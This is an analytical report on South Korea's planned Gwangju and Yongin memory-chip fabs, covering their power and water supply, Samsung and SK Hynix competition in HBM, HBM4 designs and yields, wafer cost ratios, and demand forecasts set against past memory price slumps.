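The Gwangju complex will need more than 6 gigawatts (GW), or about 1.5 GW for each of four fabs, including suppliers' share. That is 15 times the 100 megawatts often given for a large fab. The size of the fabs could partly explain the gap. If each had six cleanrooms, as Y1 will, the demand would be about 250 megawatts per cleanroom.

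KEPCO plans to supply about 3 GW from 2029 through a branch of the line between the Sinjangseong and Singwangju substations, and to build one substation inside the complex. This would be more than enough for a first fab. A second substation would raise the supply above 6 GW, but the parties still have to decide the route of the second line.

| | Gwangju | Yongin, both companies |
|---|---|---|
| Planned fabs | 4 | 10 |
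| Electricity demand | More than 6 GW | About 15 GW |
| Electricity supply | About 3 GW from 2029, the rest in a second phase | First phase for Y1 and Y2 nearly complete; later fabs need more lines |
| Water demand | 650,000 tonnes a day | 1.5 million tonnes a day |
| Water supply | 650,000 tonnes from dams; another 300,000 of recycled water under study | 1.07 million tonnes from one shared project, starting with 310,000 in May 2029 |

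#### Transmission to Yongin

Before the June announcements, the government estimated that Yongin would need about 15 GW. Nearby plants generate far less than that, so much of the power must come from the coasts over high-voltage lines. Towns along the routes often oppose the lines. KEPCO finished one line south of Seoul, from Bukdangjin to Sintangjeong, in April 2025, more than 12 years late.

On sunny days, solar farms in the southwest can produce more electricity than the region uses, and the lines north cannot carry all of the surplus. In 2024, KEPCO stopped offering most new generators in the area normal grid connections that would start before the end of 2031. A large customer in Gwangju could use some of the surplus without waiting for another line to the capital region.

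This is a strong argument for building more fabs in the southwest, but doing so would not solve Yongin's power supply problem. The companies plan the Gwangju fabs in addition to the ten at Yongin, which will still need their own transmission lines. The Gwangju fabs might even make the later Yongin fabs harder to supply, by using southwestern electricity that could otherwise have gone north.

#### Solar and wind

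Local solar and wind could provide a useful share of the fabs' electricity, but not all of it. Averaged over a year, South Korean solar panels produce roughly 15% of their maximum output, and offshore wind turbines perhaps 30%. Matching a constant 6 GW would therefore take about 40 GW of solar panels or 20 GW of offshore wind. South Korea had less than 30 GW of solar in total at the end of 2024.

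Timing is the harder problem, because a fab runs day and night. Supplying 6 GW through 14 hours of winter darkness would take 84 gigawatt-hours from wind, batteries or other power stations. The grid can supply this power from steadier sources, including the Hanbit nuclear plant on the coast northwest of Gwangju, which has a capacity of nearly 6 GW. But Hanbit already serves other customers, and the original 40-year licences of its two oldest reactors have expired. The fabs will need power from across the grid even if the companies buy enough solar and wind power to match their annual use.

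### Water

The climate ministry expects the Gwangju complex to need 650,000 tonnes of water a day. At a forum that 권 covered in August, an official of the state water company K-water said the whole city of Gwangju uses less than 500,000 tonnes a day. The ministry plans to take 300,000 tonnes from the Dongbok dam, 150,000 from the Juam and Jangheung dams, and 100,000 each from the Boseonggang and Naju dams.

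The government says the region has more than enough water for the fabs. In June the climate minister, Kim Sung-whan, said that seven dams there held about 1.5 billion tonnes and could supply 3.37 million tonnes a day for all uses, according to 김 (2026), in *'호남 반도체 물 부족' 논란에⋯기후장관 "하루 100만톤 확보 가능*. The fabs would take about a fifth of that daily supply. Three days later the ministry said it could obtain an additional 1.06 million tonnes a day, partly by switching water from hydropower to industry, according to 김 (2026), in *정부, '호남 반도체 산단' 용수 확보 세부방안 공개*. President Lee argued that the region had as much water as others but had managed it mainly for farming.

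Those totals don't show how much water would be available in a drought. During the drought of 2022 and 2023, the Dongbok reservoir, a main source of Gwangju's drinking water, fell to about a fifth of its capacity. The ministry now wants the reservoir to provide nearly half of the fabs' water. In September the National Assembly's research service questioned whether the chosen dams could supply the complex reliably, according to *"호남 반도체산단에 물 공급 제대로 될까 우려"* (반, 2026).

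The service also warned of conflict between two river basins. Gwangju is in the Yeongsan basin, but Dongbok, Juam and Boseonggang are in the neighbouring Seomjin basin. If Jangheung supplies 100,000 tonnes, as the ministry proposed in June, the Seomjin basin would provide about 450,000 of the 650,000 tonnes. People there would give up water for a plant in another basin, and farmers may need another source for some of their water.

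Recycled sewage is probably the best answer to drought, since a city produces it even when reservoirs are low. The government is studying a plan to recover 300,000 tonnes a day from Gwangju's largest treatment works. SK Hynix already uses recycled water at Cheongju, but only 29,400 tonnes a day, about a tenth as much. Expanding this will take money and equipment, because chipmaking requires extremely pure water. 서울신문's *버려지는 물 모으면 하루 100만t 확보…반도체용 '초순수' 정비 시스템 필수적* (2026) gives the same reason for not simply pumping river water to the fabs.

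Yongin needs more than twice as much water as Gwangju, but its supply project is further along. The project will draw on the Soyanggang and Chungju dams, a hydropower dam at Hwacheon and recycled sewage. The government has brought the first stage forward by 20 months to May 2029, five months before Samsung hopes to open its first fab there. That stage will provide 310,000 tonnes a day, enough for about two of the ten planned fabs, based on their average planned use.

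### The case for Gwangju and the objections

Supporters of the site first cite its land. 이 and 김 (2026), in *'250만평 국유지' 광주 군공항 반도체 산단…부지 확보 강점, 전력·용수 난제*, identify state ownership as the site's main strength and utilities as its main difficulty. The land disputes at Samsung's Yongin complex support their point about ownership. At Gwangju, the government has a few negotiations between public bodies instead of hundreds with private parties. These can still fail or run late, but the public bodies share an interest in completing them.

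The second argument is balanced national development, which Lee has called unavoidable. The government presents Gwangju as the next production base after Yongin. Spreading fabs out would also make the industry less vulnerable to a shortage of land, power or water in one area.

The number of local jobs is harder to predict. Samsung expects only about 700 new jobs from its Onyang packaging line. A fab employs far more people, but how much the region benefits will depend heavily on whether suppliers move too, which 안 describes as a central question for both the southwest and the Chungcheong region.

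The main commercial objection to Gwangju is that it is more than 250 kilometres from most of the two companies' engineers and many of their suppliers, who are near Seoul. Suppliers' technicians need to reach broken machines quickly, and experienced staff may not want to move their families. The companies replied that the air base is close to the city centre and a high-speed rail station, which would help them recruit. That makes Gwangju better than a remote site in South Jeolla, but still worse than Yongin. Two or four fabs might eventually attract enough suppliers to form a local industry, but the first fab will have to rely on people and parts from the north.

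Critics also say that politics determined the location. Yang Uk of the Asan Institute, a research organisation in Seoul, told Park that the choice of Gwangju looked like an attempt to hold on to support in the region, a stronghold of Lee's party. He said a political motive was not wrong in itself but became a problem when it interfered with security. SK Hynix's interest in overseas sites just before the announcement suggests that government pressure mattered. Still, the companies have their own good reasons to want another site, because land and power transmission near Seoul are limited. American trade officials have cited the complex in a complaint about excess capacity.

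For residents of Gwangju, the plan would replace aircraft noise with construction traffic, power lines and new demand on their main reservoir. The aircraft would move to Muan, whose residents have more bargaining power because they can vote on the move. If they refused, the government could afford to raise the 1 trillion won package considerably, since it is small next to the cost of the fabs.

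## Sales and product data on the race to supply AI memory

M15X is the only new plant described so far that is making chips. Samsung and SK Hynix are therefore competing to supply AI memory almost entirely from factories they already had, and Samsung has been catching up quickly. Its share of HBM revenue rose from 15% to 33% in the year to mid-2026, while SK Hynix's fell from 64% to 50%. At least one investment bank thinks Samsung took the lead in the third quarter, but its estimate is hard to reconcile with Samsung's own account.

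Most of the change so far came from whether chips passed customers' tests, not from new fabs. Capacity will matter more in 2027, because Samsung and SK Hynix have already settled prices and volumes for the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) they expect to make that year.

### HBM revenue shares

The most widely quoted figures come from the research firm Counterpoint. The table uses the numbers 박 (2026) reported in September in *삼성전자, 2Q HBM 점유율 21%→33% '껑충'*.

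| Quarter | SK Hynix | Samsung | Micron |
|---|---|---|---|
| April to June 2025 | 64% | 15% | About 21% (the remainder) |
| January to March 2026 | 58% | 21% | 21% |
| April to June 2026 | 50% | 33% | 18% |

The last row adds up to 101% because of rounding. Samsung's share jumped to 23% in the third quarter of 2025, slipped to 22% and then 21% over the next two quarters, and jumped again in the spring of 2026.

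These are shares of revenue, so they depend on prices as well as the amount of memory shipped. HBM4 sells for more than HBM3E, so a company that switches early can gain share without shipping more gigabytes. HBM3E still brought in most of the industry's HBM revenue in the second quarter, according to *Samsung narrows HBM gap with SK hynix* (Jie, 2026). Counterpoint estimates the amounts because neither Korean company reports HBM revenue separately.

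The order is different for DRAM as a whole, where Samsung had 38% of revenue in the second quarter, SK Hynix 25% and Micron 24%. 钛媒体's *机构：美光DRAM市场份额紧追SK海力士，位列第三* reports Counterpoint's explanation that SK Hynix's heavier reliance on HBM lowered its share because conventional DRAM prices were rising much faster. SK Hynix recovered to 29% in the third quarter, and Samsung stayed at 38%, according to 凤凰网's *全球DRAM市场营收同比暴增369%* (2026).

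### The disputed third quarter

In late October the investment bank Bernstein estimated that Samsung's HBM revenue had grown 33% in the third quarter, to $8.7 billion, and that SK Hynix's had grown 11%, to $7.6 billion. That would put Samsung ahead for the first time in the current HBM boom.

According to *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* (권, 2026), Bernstein worked from South Korean export statistics. It counted HBM exports from South Chungcheong province, where Samsung packages its stacks, as Samsung's, and those from North Chungcheong and Gyeonggi, where SK Hynix has its plants, as SK Hynix's.

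This method has the advantage of using recorded shipments, but it has several weaknesses:

- Gyeonggi also contains Samsung's main fabs, so the split works only if Samsung sends out nearly all its finished HBM from South Chungcheong.
- A stack may cross the border in one quarter and count as revenue in another. Exports from SK Hynix's provinces almost doubled between August and September, so a few weeks' difference in timing could change the result.
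- The destination is often a packaging plant, not the buyer. Malaysia took 22% of September's HBM exports, and Bernstein could only infer that most of that came from SK Hynix.

Bernstein also found that Samsung's exports in September were worth about four times as much per kilogram as SK Hynix's, and took this as a sign that Samsung was selling more HBM4. Price alone can't explain a difference that large. The two companies may export HBM at different stages of packaging, in which case the weights are not comparable.

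Bernstein and Counterpoint already disagreed about the second quarter. Bernstein's growth rates imply that the two companies were nearly equal, with about $6.5 billion for Samsung and $6.8 billion for SK Hynix, while Counterpoint put SK Hynix 50% ahead of Samsung. The table shows how much the third-quarter result depends on this starting point. Both rows assume that Micron kept its 18% share.

| Calculation for July to September 2026 | Samsung | SK Hynix |
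|---|---|---|
| Bernstein's revenue estimates | 44% | 38% |
| Counterpoint's second-quarter shares, with Bernstein's growth rates | 36% | 46% |

Samsung's own statement is closer to the second row. In July it set a goal of an HBM share equal to its DRAM share in the second half of the year, and in October it said it appeared to have reached that goal already. Its DRAM share was 37.8% in the third quarter, according to TrendForce figures in *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장* (박, 2026). SK Hynix was probably still slightly ahead, because Samsung would have had good reason to announce that it had overtaken its main rival, though it could have passed its goal without saying so.

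Counterpoint and the Swiss bank UBS both expect Samsung to be the largest HBM supplier in 2027. UBS forecasts a 41% share for Samsung and 39% for SK Hynix, measured in bits shipped rather than revenue. The two-point gap is well within the error of any such forecast, since estimates differ widely even for a quarter that has already ended.

HBM is also a smaller part of both businesses than its prominence suggests, and most of their money in 2026 has come from conventional memory. Xinhua's *Samsung Electronics posts record Q3 profit, revenue on surging chip demand* (2026) reports quarterly chip revenue of 147.1 trillion won (about $110 billion) for Samsung. Bernstein estimates that HBM accounted for 8% of that and just under 10% of SK Hynix's revenue.

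### Two designs for HBM4

Samsung took more technical risk with HBM4 than SK Hynix did. It combined its newest DRAM process with a base die from its own foundry business. SK Hynix kept the DRAM process it used for HBM3E and bought its base die from TSMC.

| | Samsung | SK Hynix |
|---|---|---|
| DRAM process | 1c, the sixth generation of 10-nanometre-class DRAM | 1b, the fifth generation |
| Base die | Own foundry, 4-nanometre process | TSMC, reportedly a 12-nanometre process |
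| Speed of each data line | 11.7 gigabits per second (Gbps), up to 13 | More than 10 Gbps in September 2025; 11.7 by January 2026 |
| Commercial shipments | From February 2026 | In volume from the third quarter of 2026 |

A finer DRAM process fits more data on a wafer and uses less power for each bit. The power saving matters in a stack, where the chips heat one another and the lower ones have no direct route to the cooler on top. A finer process also helps reduce power use in the base die, which drives all the traffic between the stack and the processor.

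The disadvantage is lower yield, because a maker usually loses many more chips in the first year of a new process than in the third. SK Hynix avoided this problem by using a process it had used for years. It could also rely on TSMC, which makes Nvidia's processors and mounts the HBM stacks beside them.

박 reports that Samsung's HBM4 runs 22% faster per data line than the fastest HBM3E, which reached 9.6 Gbps. The gain for a whole stack is much larger because HBM4 has 2,048 data lines, twice as many as HBM3E. At 11.7 Gbps per line, an HBM4 stack can transfer about 3,000 gigabytes per second, compared with about 1,230 for HBM3E. At 13 Gbps per line, it would reach about 3,330.

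Both companies have demonstrated 11.7 Gbps, so by these published speeds SK Hynix is not far behind despite its older process. But a demonstration does not prove that either company can deliver what buyers need, which is that speed in every stack, at the temperatures inside a working server and at an acceptable yield.

#### Yields

Neither company has published a yield percentage for HBM4. Samsung said in October that its 4-nanometre base die had the best yield its foundry had ever achieved so early in production (권, 2026, *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상"*). This is encouraging for the base die, but the twelve 1c DRAM chips above it were the larger risk.

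SK Hynix said the day before that its HBM4 yield was above plan and that it had raised its target. 권 and 박 report that the company described its yields in both the fab and the packaging plant as among the best in the industry. A yield can beat a cautious plan and still be low, so neither statement shows which company wastes less silicon. SK Hynix's statement is somewhat more informative because it covers the finished stack and because, as 박 (2026) notes in *SK하이닉스 "커스텀 HBM 중요해져…주요 고객과 프로젝트 진행"*, the company revised its production plan as a result.

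### What customers test before they buy

Qualification takes months because one faulty HBM stack can ruin a processor that costs tens of thousands of dollars. Buyers check that every data line works at the required speed, that the stack stays within its power and heat limits, and that it survives repeated heating and cooling without cracked joints. They also test it next to the real processor, because a stack that works on its own may not exchange data reliably once mounted.

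Timing gets harder as speeds rise. At 11.7 Gbps, each bit lasts about 85 trillionths of a second, and the processor has to read all 2,048 lines in that time. A slight mismatch between the data signals and the clock that times them therefore produces errors.

SK Hynix seems to have had this kind of trouble. TrendForce reported in June 2026 that problems aligning HBM4's data signals had delayed the company's qualification and pushed full production back to the third quarter. SK Hynix has not confirmed the cause, but the timing matches what it told investors in October. According to the call transcript that 董 published, the company said volume production and shipments of HBM4 had begun in the third quarter. Samsung had started commercial shipments to its largest customer about five months earlier.

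The positions were reversed in the previous generation. Evertiq, a trade news site, described Samsung as struggling to expand its HBM3E supply to Nvidia around its third-quarter 2024 results, amid reports that it had failed quality tests. Samsung did not announce that it was supplying HBM3E to Nvidia until a year later, according to Financial News' *"Thank You, Memory" Samsung Electronics Achieves Highest-Ever Quarterly Revenue* (2025). In both generations, the company that qualified late lost ground despite decades of making DRAM.

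董 relays a press report that Nvidia quietly lowered the bandwidth it required from HBM4 to ease the shortage. If the report is correct, Samsung's extra speed is now worth less to Nvidia, and more of SK Hynix's output will meet the lower requirement.

### Supply to Nvidia and other buyers

Samsung forecast in July that its HBM4 sales would more than triple in the third quarter (Chen, 2026, *Samsung sees tripled HBM4 sales in 3Q26*; S&P Global, 2026), and it met that forecast. HBM4 made up about 60% of Samsung's HBM revenue in the quarter, close to the "more than 60 percent" it had predicted for the second half as a whole.

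Samsung's HBM4 sales tripled in the third quarter, but its total HBM sales grew more slowly because much of the new product replaced the old. On Bernstein's figures, Samsung sold about $5.2 billion of HBM4, up from at most $1.7 billion, while its sales of older HBM must have fallen from at least $4.8 billion to about $3.5 billion. Total HBM sales therefore rose by about $2.2 billion.

SK Hynix is about a quarter behind in the same transition. Nam reports that it expects HBM4 to overtake HBM3E in shipments and revenue in the fourth quarter. Its HBM revenue should then rise relative to Samsung's, since more of its output will sell at the higher HBM4 price. Samsung's earlier changeover may therefore have inflated its third-quarter share.

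Samsung said it had sold all its HBM for 2027 at its target prices. SK Hynix has also settled its terms for the year, and said HBM customers had requested more than twice what it could supply. These are sellers' statements, and customers in a shortage often request more than they need in the hope of getting enough. Signed volumes and prices for a whole year are stronger evidence of demand than requests.

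#### Nvidia

Nvidia is the largest buyer, and its Rubin processors are the main market for HBM4, so its production schedule affects how much each supplier can sell. 권 mentions changes to that schedule as one reason HBM4 sales were hard to predict in 2026.

NVIDIA (2026) announced that it and SK Group had signed letters of intent in July for a partnership worth more than $500 billion. Under the memory part, SK Hynix will supply Nvidia long term and the two will develop future generations of HBM together. Nvidia didn't say in the announcement how much of the sum is for memory. The partnership also covers SK Telecom data centres of up to 2 gigawatts, which will use Rubin processors with SK Hynix's HBM4 and are due to start opening in 2027. A letter of intent doesn't oblige Nvidia to buy any particular number of HBM stacks. The main value to SK Hynix is early knowledge of what Nvidia will need,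 which could help it avoid another late qualification.

SK Hynix is also working with major customers on custom HBM, in which the buyer helps decide what the stack does. A custom design would make it harder for a customer to change suppliers, because a rival's standard stack could not directly replace it.

#### Buyers other than Nvidia

Samsung had customers for HBM3E before Nvidia accepted it. AMD, Nvidia's main competitor in AI processors, said in June 2025 that its MI350 series used HBM3E from Samsung and Micron. Google and other companies that design their own AI chips also buy HBM, often through partners such as Broadcom.

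OpenAI made the largest request, in a letter of intent it signed with SK Hynix in October 2025 for its Stargate data-centre project. The Korea Times' *SK hynix's memory chips sold out through next year upon strong demand* (2025) reports that, according to SK Hynix, the request was more than twice the world's HBM capacity at the time, measured in wafers. No supplier could have met that from existing plants, so the letter is better evidence of OpenAI's ambitions than of orders. Samsung signed a similar letter.

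### The plan for eight-layer stacks

Samsung and SK Hynix aim to start volume shipments of eight-layer HBM4 to Nvidia in the second quarter of 2027, according to a Korean report cited in *Samsung, SK Hynix eye 2Q27 shipments of 8-layer HBM4 to Nvidia* (Wang, 2026). The current product has twelve layers. Nvidia was reconsidering the memory for Rubin Ultra, the successor to Rubin.

SK Hynix says the customer asked for smaller stacks because it wants to build more processors from a limited supply of DRAM chips. A batch of 1,200 chips makes 100 stacks of twelve or 150 stacks of eight. At eight stacks per processor, the twelve-chip stacks are enough for 12 processors, and the eight-chip stacks for 18.

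| Type of stack | Capacity of one stack | Capacity of eight stacks | Stacks from 1,200 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve-layer HBM4 | 36 GB | 288 GB | 100 |
| Eight-layer HBM4 | 24 GB | 192 GB | 150 |
| Eight-layer HBM4E, with 4 GB chips | 32 GB | 256 GB | 150 |

A processor with eight-layer HBM4 stacks has a third less memory than one with twelve-layer stacks but the same number of data lines, so its memory need not be slower. Shorter stacks are also easier to make. If 99% of bonds are good, 92% of eight-layer stacks will work, compared with 89% of twelve-layer ones.

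HBM4E, the next version, has larger-capacity chips that would make up much of the difference. SK Hynix told investors that its supply plans allowed for a move from twelve-layer HBM4 to eight-layer HBM4E. Eight-layer HBM4E is a different product from the eight-layer HBM4 in Wang's report, though Nvidia could use one and then the other. Samsung and SK Hynix both supplied HBM4E samples in the second quarter of 2026. Samsung plans to begin mass production in the first half of 2027 and increase it in the second half.

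The change would move some of the shortage from DRAM to base dies and packaging. Making 150 stacks instead of 100 takes 50% more base dies, as well as more testing and mounting. SK Hynix would need more base dies from TSMC. Samsung makes its own, but its foundry is busy too. 권 reports that Samsung expects demand for its 8-nanometre and finer processes to exceed capacity in 2027, so base dies will compete with outside customers' chips for space on the 4-nanometre lines.

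### The wafer cost of HBM

HBM takes more wafer area per bit than conventional DRAM partly because its copper columns and the circuits for its very wide data connection take up space that could otherwise hold memory cells. Most of the remaining difference comes from working chips lost during stacking.

Micron has put the ratio at about 3 to 1 for HBM3E, meaning that a wafer used for HBM3E yields about a third as many bits as it would if used for DDR5 on the same process. Micron has also said that the ratio rises with each generation, so it is likely somewhat above 3 for HBM4. Neither Samsung nor SK Hynix has published its own ratio. A ratio of this size could arise if, for example, an HBM chip needed twice as much area per bit as DDR5 and only 70% of the good chips ended up in a working stack, since 2 divided by 0.7 is about 2.9.

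The ratio determines how much memory output falls when a company moves wafers to HBM. Suppose a company processes 100,000 DRAM wafers a month and moves 20,000 of them to HBM. At a ratio of 3, those 20,000 wafers produce as many bits as 6,667 conventional ones. The company's total output falls by about 13%, to the equivalent of 86,667 conventional wafers.

| Wafers moved to HBM | Ratio | Conventional output | HBM output, in conventional wafers | Change in total bits |
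|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 3 | 80,000 | 6,667 | −13% |
| 20,000 | 4 | 80,000 | 5,000 | −15% |
| 40,000 | 3 | 60,000 | 13,333 | −27% |

The supply of ordinary memory falls by more than total output, because the HBM bits go to other customers. In the first row, it falls by 20%. To restore total output, the company would have to add 13,333 conventional wafers a month or get 15% more bits from every wafer.

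The same arithmetic applies to the pledge to double memory capacity. If a company went from 100,000 wafers, all conventional, to 200,000, and used 80,000 of the new ones for HBM at a third as many bits per wafer, its bit output would rise by only 47%.

Samsung's choice of the 1c process somewhat reduces the number of wafers it needs for HBM, as each wafer holds more chips than it would with 1b. But 1c wafers would also produce the most DDR5, so Samsung gives up more conventional memory for each wafer it uses for HBM. Both companies will probably have to give up more conventional memory for later generations of HBM. Samsung said in October that HBM4E and the following generation, HBM5, have larger chips and need more steps to add metal wiring, which will limit supply further.

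Until now, HBM's higher price has not fully made up for the extra wafers it needs. *SK하이닉스 "내년 HBM 가격·물량 협의 완료…HBM4 가치 반영"* (박, 2026) reports that SK Hynix expects the difference in profitability between HBM and conventional DRAM to narrow in 2027 because the new contracts reflect HBM4's higher value. Higher HBM prices can narrow the gap only if conventional DRAM has been more profitable, so in 2026 both companies could often earn more by making less HBM.

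### Opening dates and processor generations

Nvidia introduces a new processor about once a year. Its March 2025 roadmap listed Rubin for the second half of 2026, Rubin Ultra for the second half of 2027 and a new design called Feynman for 2028. Nvidia has not given dates for anything after Feynman, and the dates it has given may slip, so the table below matches fabs to processors only approximately. It allows a few months after a fab's first wafers for stacking, testing and mounting the chips.

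| Plant | Opening | First effect on HBM supply | Nvidia processors due around then |
|---|---|---|---|
| M15X (SK Hynix) | October 2025; full by the end of 2026 | Already making DRAM for HBM4 | Rubin |
| Y1 (SK Hynix) | February 2027 | Early 2028 | Rubin Ultra in its first year, then Feynman |
| P&T7 (SK Hynix, packaging) | End of 2027 | 2028 | Rubin Ultra, then Feynman |
| P5 (Samsung) | 2028 | Mid-2028 to 2029 | Feynman |
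| Onyang line 5 (Samsung, packaging) | June 2028 | Second half of 2028 | Feynman |
| Y2 (SK Hynix) | June 2029 | Mid-2030 | Not announced |
| Gwangju (both) | June 2030 (government target) | Late 2030 at the earliest | Not announced |

M15X is the only new plant that can affect the competition to supply memory for Rubin. SK Hynix expects M15X and wider use of the 1c process to increase its DRAM bit shipments by about 25% in the fourth quarter. That is a large increase for three months, and it would come while SK Hynix is trying to win back HBM4 orders.

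Y1's first cleanroom opens several months before Rubin Ultra is due, but its first production wafers will come too late for the earliest of those processors. Its DRAM could go into Rubin Ultra during 2028, when Nvidia would be producing that processor in volume. Counterpoint likewise expects no output from the main new fabs before 2028.

Samsung will have nothing comparable in 2027. P5 and Onyang line 5 will open in time for Feynman at best, so Samsung has to use its existing plants to defend its gains. If Rubin Ultra sells well through 2028, SK Hynix will benefit from having a new fab and packaging plant several months before Samsung does. An early start at P5 would shorten that gap.

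Y2 and the Gwangju fabs won't affect the current competition to supply AI memory. By the time they ship chips, Nvidia will probably have introduced at least one processor after Feynman, and HBM4 will be an old product. The fabs can still be useful, because the companies can equip the cleanrooms for whatever the market needs by then. Neither company can know today which of them will have the better HBM design in 2030, so both are betting that the extra capacity will be worth having either way.

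### Whether capacity or quality changed the shares

Samsung's first jump, in the third quarter of 2025, is the clearest case of quality, rather than new capacity, raising sales. Its HBM sales volume rose by roughly 85% in three months, according to Financial News' *Samsung Electronics Completes Development of HBM4 and Ships Samples* (2025). No company can build and equip a fab in that time, so Samsung must already have had the wafers and packaging lines, or finished stock, and lacked only willing customers. The increase came as it moved its whole HBM range to HBM3E and began supplying Nvidia.

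Counterpoint links the second jump, to 33% in the spring of 2026, to Samsung's expanded HBM4 shipments, which must have helped but don't explain all of it. If Samsung's HBM4 sales more than tripled in the following quarter to reach 60% of its HBM revenue, they made up at most about 27% of that revenue in the second quarter, using Bernstein's growth rate. That accounts for about 9 points of Samsung's 33% share, less than the 12 points it had gained since the winter. Samsung must therefore also have gained share in HBM3E, where it had qualified late and still had customers to win over.

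SK Hynix's loss of HBM share also began with a product problem. TrendForce reported that the company moved some capacity to DDR5 and LPDDR5 when qualification of its HBM4 ran late. A shortage of fabs would instead have left it with approved products it could not make enough of. The delay did little financial damage because conventional DRAM was so profitable. SK Hynix's DRAM revenue rose 43% in the third quarter, more than twice as fast as Samsung's.

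Samsung had to qualify its HBM before it could sell to the largest buyers, but its gain also depended on its existing capacity. As the largest DRAM maker, it could supply stacks in quantity once customers approved them. A smaller company with an equally good product could not have gained 12 points in one quarter.

The balance is likely to shift in 2027. Both companies now have approved HBM4 products and more requests than they can meet. A customer that prefers SK Hynix's stacks may have to take Samsung's, or the reverse, so market shares should follow output more closely than before. Raising yield then increases output just as adding a production line does. A company that raises the share of its chips that end up in working stacks from 70% to 77% gets 10% more HBM from the same wafers.

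HBM4E could change the two companies' relative positions in the second half of the year. Each new generation of memory has to pass the tests again, and in the last two generations, either the leader lost ground or the company that was behind stayed behind for a year. Neither Samsung nor SK Hynix has announced that Nvidia has approved its HBM4E for volume supply.

The quickest way for either company to make more HBM is to shift wafers back from conventional DRAM, which takes far less time than building a fab. SK Hynix's new contracts give it more reason to do so, but its commitments to server memory buyers limit how many wafers it can shift. Those buyers are also short of chips and have signed long-term agreements of their own.

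## Demand forecasts and the dispute over excess capacity

Customer contracts already cover much of what Samsung and SK Hynix can make in 2027 and 2028. The case for the fabs that open later depends on forecasts. SK Hynix expects investment in AI data centres to grow sevenfold between 2025 and 2030, and the research firm Omdia expects demand for memory to more than double. But memory prices have collapsed twice since 2018, each time after the industry expanded during a boom, and the US government says South Korea is again adding capacity without regard to demand.

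### Who made the forecasts

| What is growing | Source | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI data-centre investment, from $466 billion to $3.379 trillion | SK Hynix | 2025 to 2030 | 48.6% |
| Demand for DRAM and for NAND | Omdia | 2025 to 2030 | 19% each |
| South Korean memory capacity, if it doubles | Government pledge | Mid-2026 to mid-2031 | 14.9% |

SK Hynix used the investment forecast to justify its 1,100 trillion won plan, as Song reported in June. The company sells memory, so it has an interest in a high forecast. If investment grew at a steady rate, it would total about $9.4 trillion from 2025 to 2030. The consultancy McKinsey estimated in April 2025 that AI data centres would need $5.2 trillion by 2030, with a range of $3.7 trillion to $7.9 trillion. The $9.4 trillion total is above that range, though McKinsey's estimate is more than a year older than SK Hynix's forecast.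 Nvidia told investors in November 2025 to expect $3 trillion to $4 trillion a year by the end of the decade, which agrees with SK Hynix, but Nvidia also has an interest in a high forecast because it sells to data centres.

Investment of $3.4 trillion a year would be more than 2% of the world's likely economic output in 2030. AI companies and their lenders would have to believe they could earn that money back. But new fabs could still be needed even if the forecast is far too high. At half the forecast growth rate, investment would triple to about $1.4 trillion.

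Omdia doesn't make memory, so its forecast is more independent. But SK Hynix cited it when announcing the Y2 and M17 fabs in August, and a company is unlikely to publicise a forecast that weakens the case for its own investment. The 19% annual growth probably refers to bits of memory rather than revenue. At that rate, demand in 2030 would be 2.4 times the 2025 level, while DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was already 4.7 times that of a year earlier. If Omdia meant revenue, it would be predicting a collapse in prices, and SK Hynix would hardly have quoted it.

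Memory demand can grow much more slowly than AI investment because phones, personal computers and ordinary servers also use a lot of memory. AI investment includes spending on buildings, power equipment and processors, and it rises with their prices.

Neil Shah of the research firm Counterpoint told CNBC that SK Hynix's new fabs were meant for demand from 2029 onwards, and that prices could stay high through 2028 if demand kept outpacing planned capacity, according to TechRepublic. His comments support the companies' view of the present shortage but offer little evidence about the Gwangju fabs, which will not make chips before 2030.

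### Wafers and bits

Doubling capacity in five years requires growth of 14.9% a year. Demand growing 19% a year would reach 2.39 times its starting level over the same period, so at first sight it would end up 19% higher than supply.

The comparison fails because the two rates measure different things. SK Hynix aims to double the number of wafers it can process, and the government's pledge probably means something similar, but customers buy bits. A fab's bit output is the number of wafers multiplied by the bits per wafer, which also changes from year to year, rising with a newer process and falling with a move to HBM.

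| Change in bits per wafer, per year | Growth in bits if wafers double in five years | Bits after five years |
|---|---|---|
| −3% | 11.4% a year | 1.7 times |
| 0% | 14.9% a year | 2.0 times |
| +3.6% | 19.0% a year | 2.4 times |
| +8% | 24.1% a year | 2.9 times |

The break-even point is therefore a gain of 3.6% a year in bits per wafer, including the effect of HBM. At Micron's 3-to-1 ratio, a company that doubled its wafers but used 40% of them for HBM would get only 47% more bits. To reach 2.39 times the original output, it would need process improvements that put 10.2% more bits on each wafer every year. That is demanding, because SK Hynix's managers said in October that finer processes were bringing smaller gains of this kind.

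The pledge also covers only South Korea, while Omdia's forecast is for the world. The two Korean companies make about two-thirds of the world's memory. If they doubled their wafer capacity and other makers added none, world capacity would grow by 10.8% a year. It would grow by 14.9% if the others doubled too, and by 18.5% if the others tripled. The two-thirds figure slightly overstates South Korea's share, since both companies make some of their memory in China.

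Reasonable assumptions about processes, HBM and rivals can therefore lead to a forecast of either a shortage or a surplus by 2031. A surplus would probably lower prices and profits before it left chips unsold, because buyers who cannot afford memory at today's prices would return if it became cheaper.

### The downturns of 2018 to 2019 and 2022 to 2023

Memory makers usually decide to expand when prices are high, but their fabs open two or more years later. Several companies respond to the same prices, so their new capacity tends to come online at about the same time. By then they have paid for the buildings and machines, so each can gain by running its fab as long as the price covers materials, power and labour. Prices can therefore fall well below the full cost of making a chip before anyone cuts production.

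The table uses TrendForce's contract prices for an 8-gigabit DDR4 chip, which was the standard type of DRAM at the time, and the operating results the two companies reported.

| | 2018 to 2019 | 2022 to 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| DRAM price at the peak | $8.19 (September 2018) | $4.10 (September 2021) |
| DRAM price at the bottom | $2.81 (December 2019) | $1.30 (September 2023) |
| Fall | 66% | 68% |
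| SK Hynix operating result | From 20.8 trillion won profit to 2.7 trillion profit | From 6.8 trillion won profit to 7.7 trillion loss |
| Samsung chip division operating result | From 44.6 trillion won profit to 14.0 trillion profit | From 23.8 trillion won profit to 14.9 trillion loss |

The 2023 losses came to about $5.9 billion at SK Hynix and $11.4 billion at Samsung's chip division.

Two SK Hynix fabs show how the memory market can change before a new fab opens. The company announced its M15 fab at Cheongju in December 2016, when NAND was scarce, and opened it in October 2018, after NAND prices had been falling for most of a year. It began building its next fab, M16, in late 2018, as DRAM prices turned down, and opened it in February 2021 during a recovery. M16 was still adding output when the next slump began.

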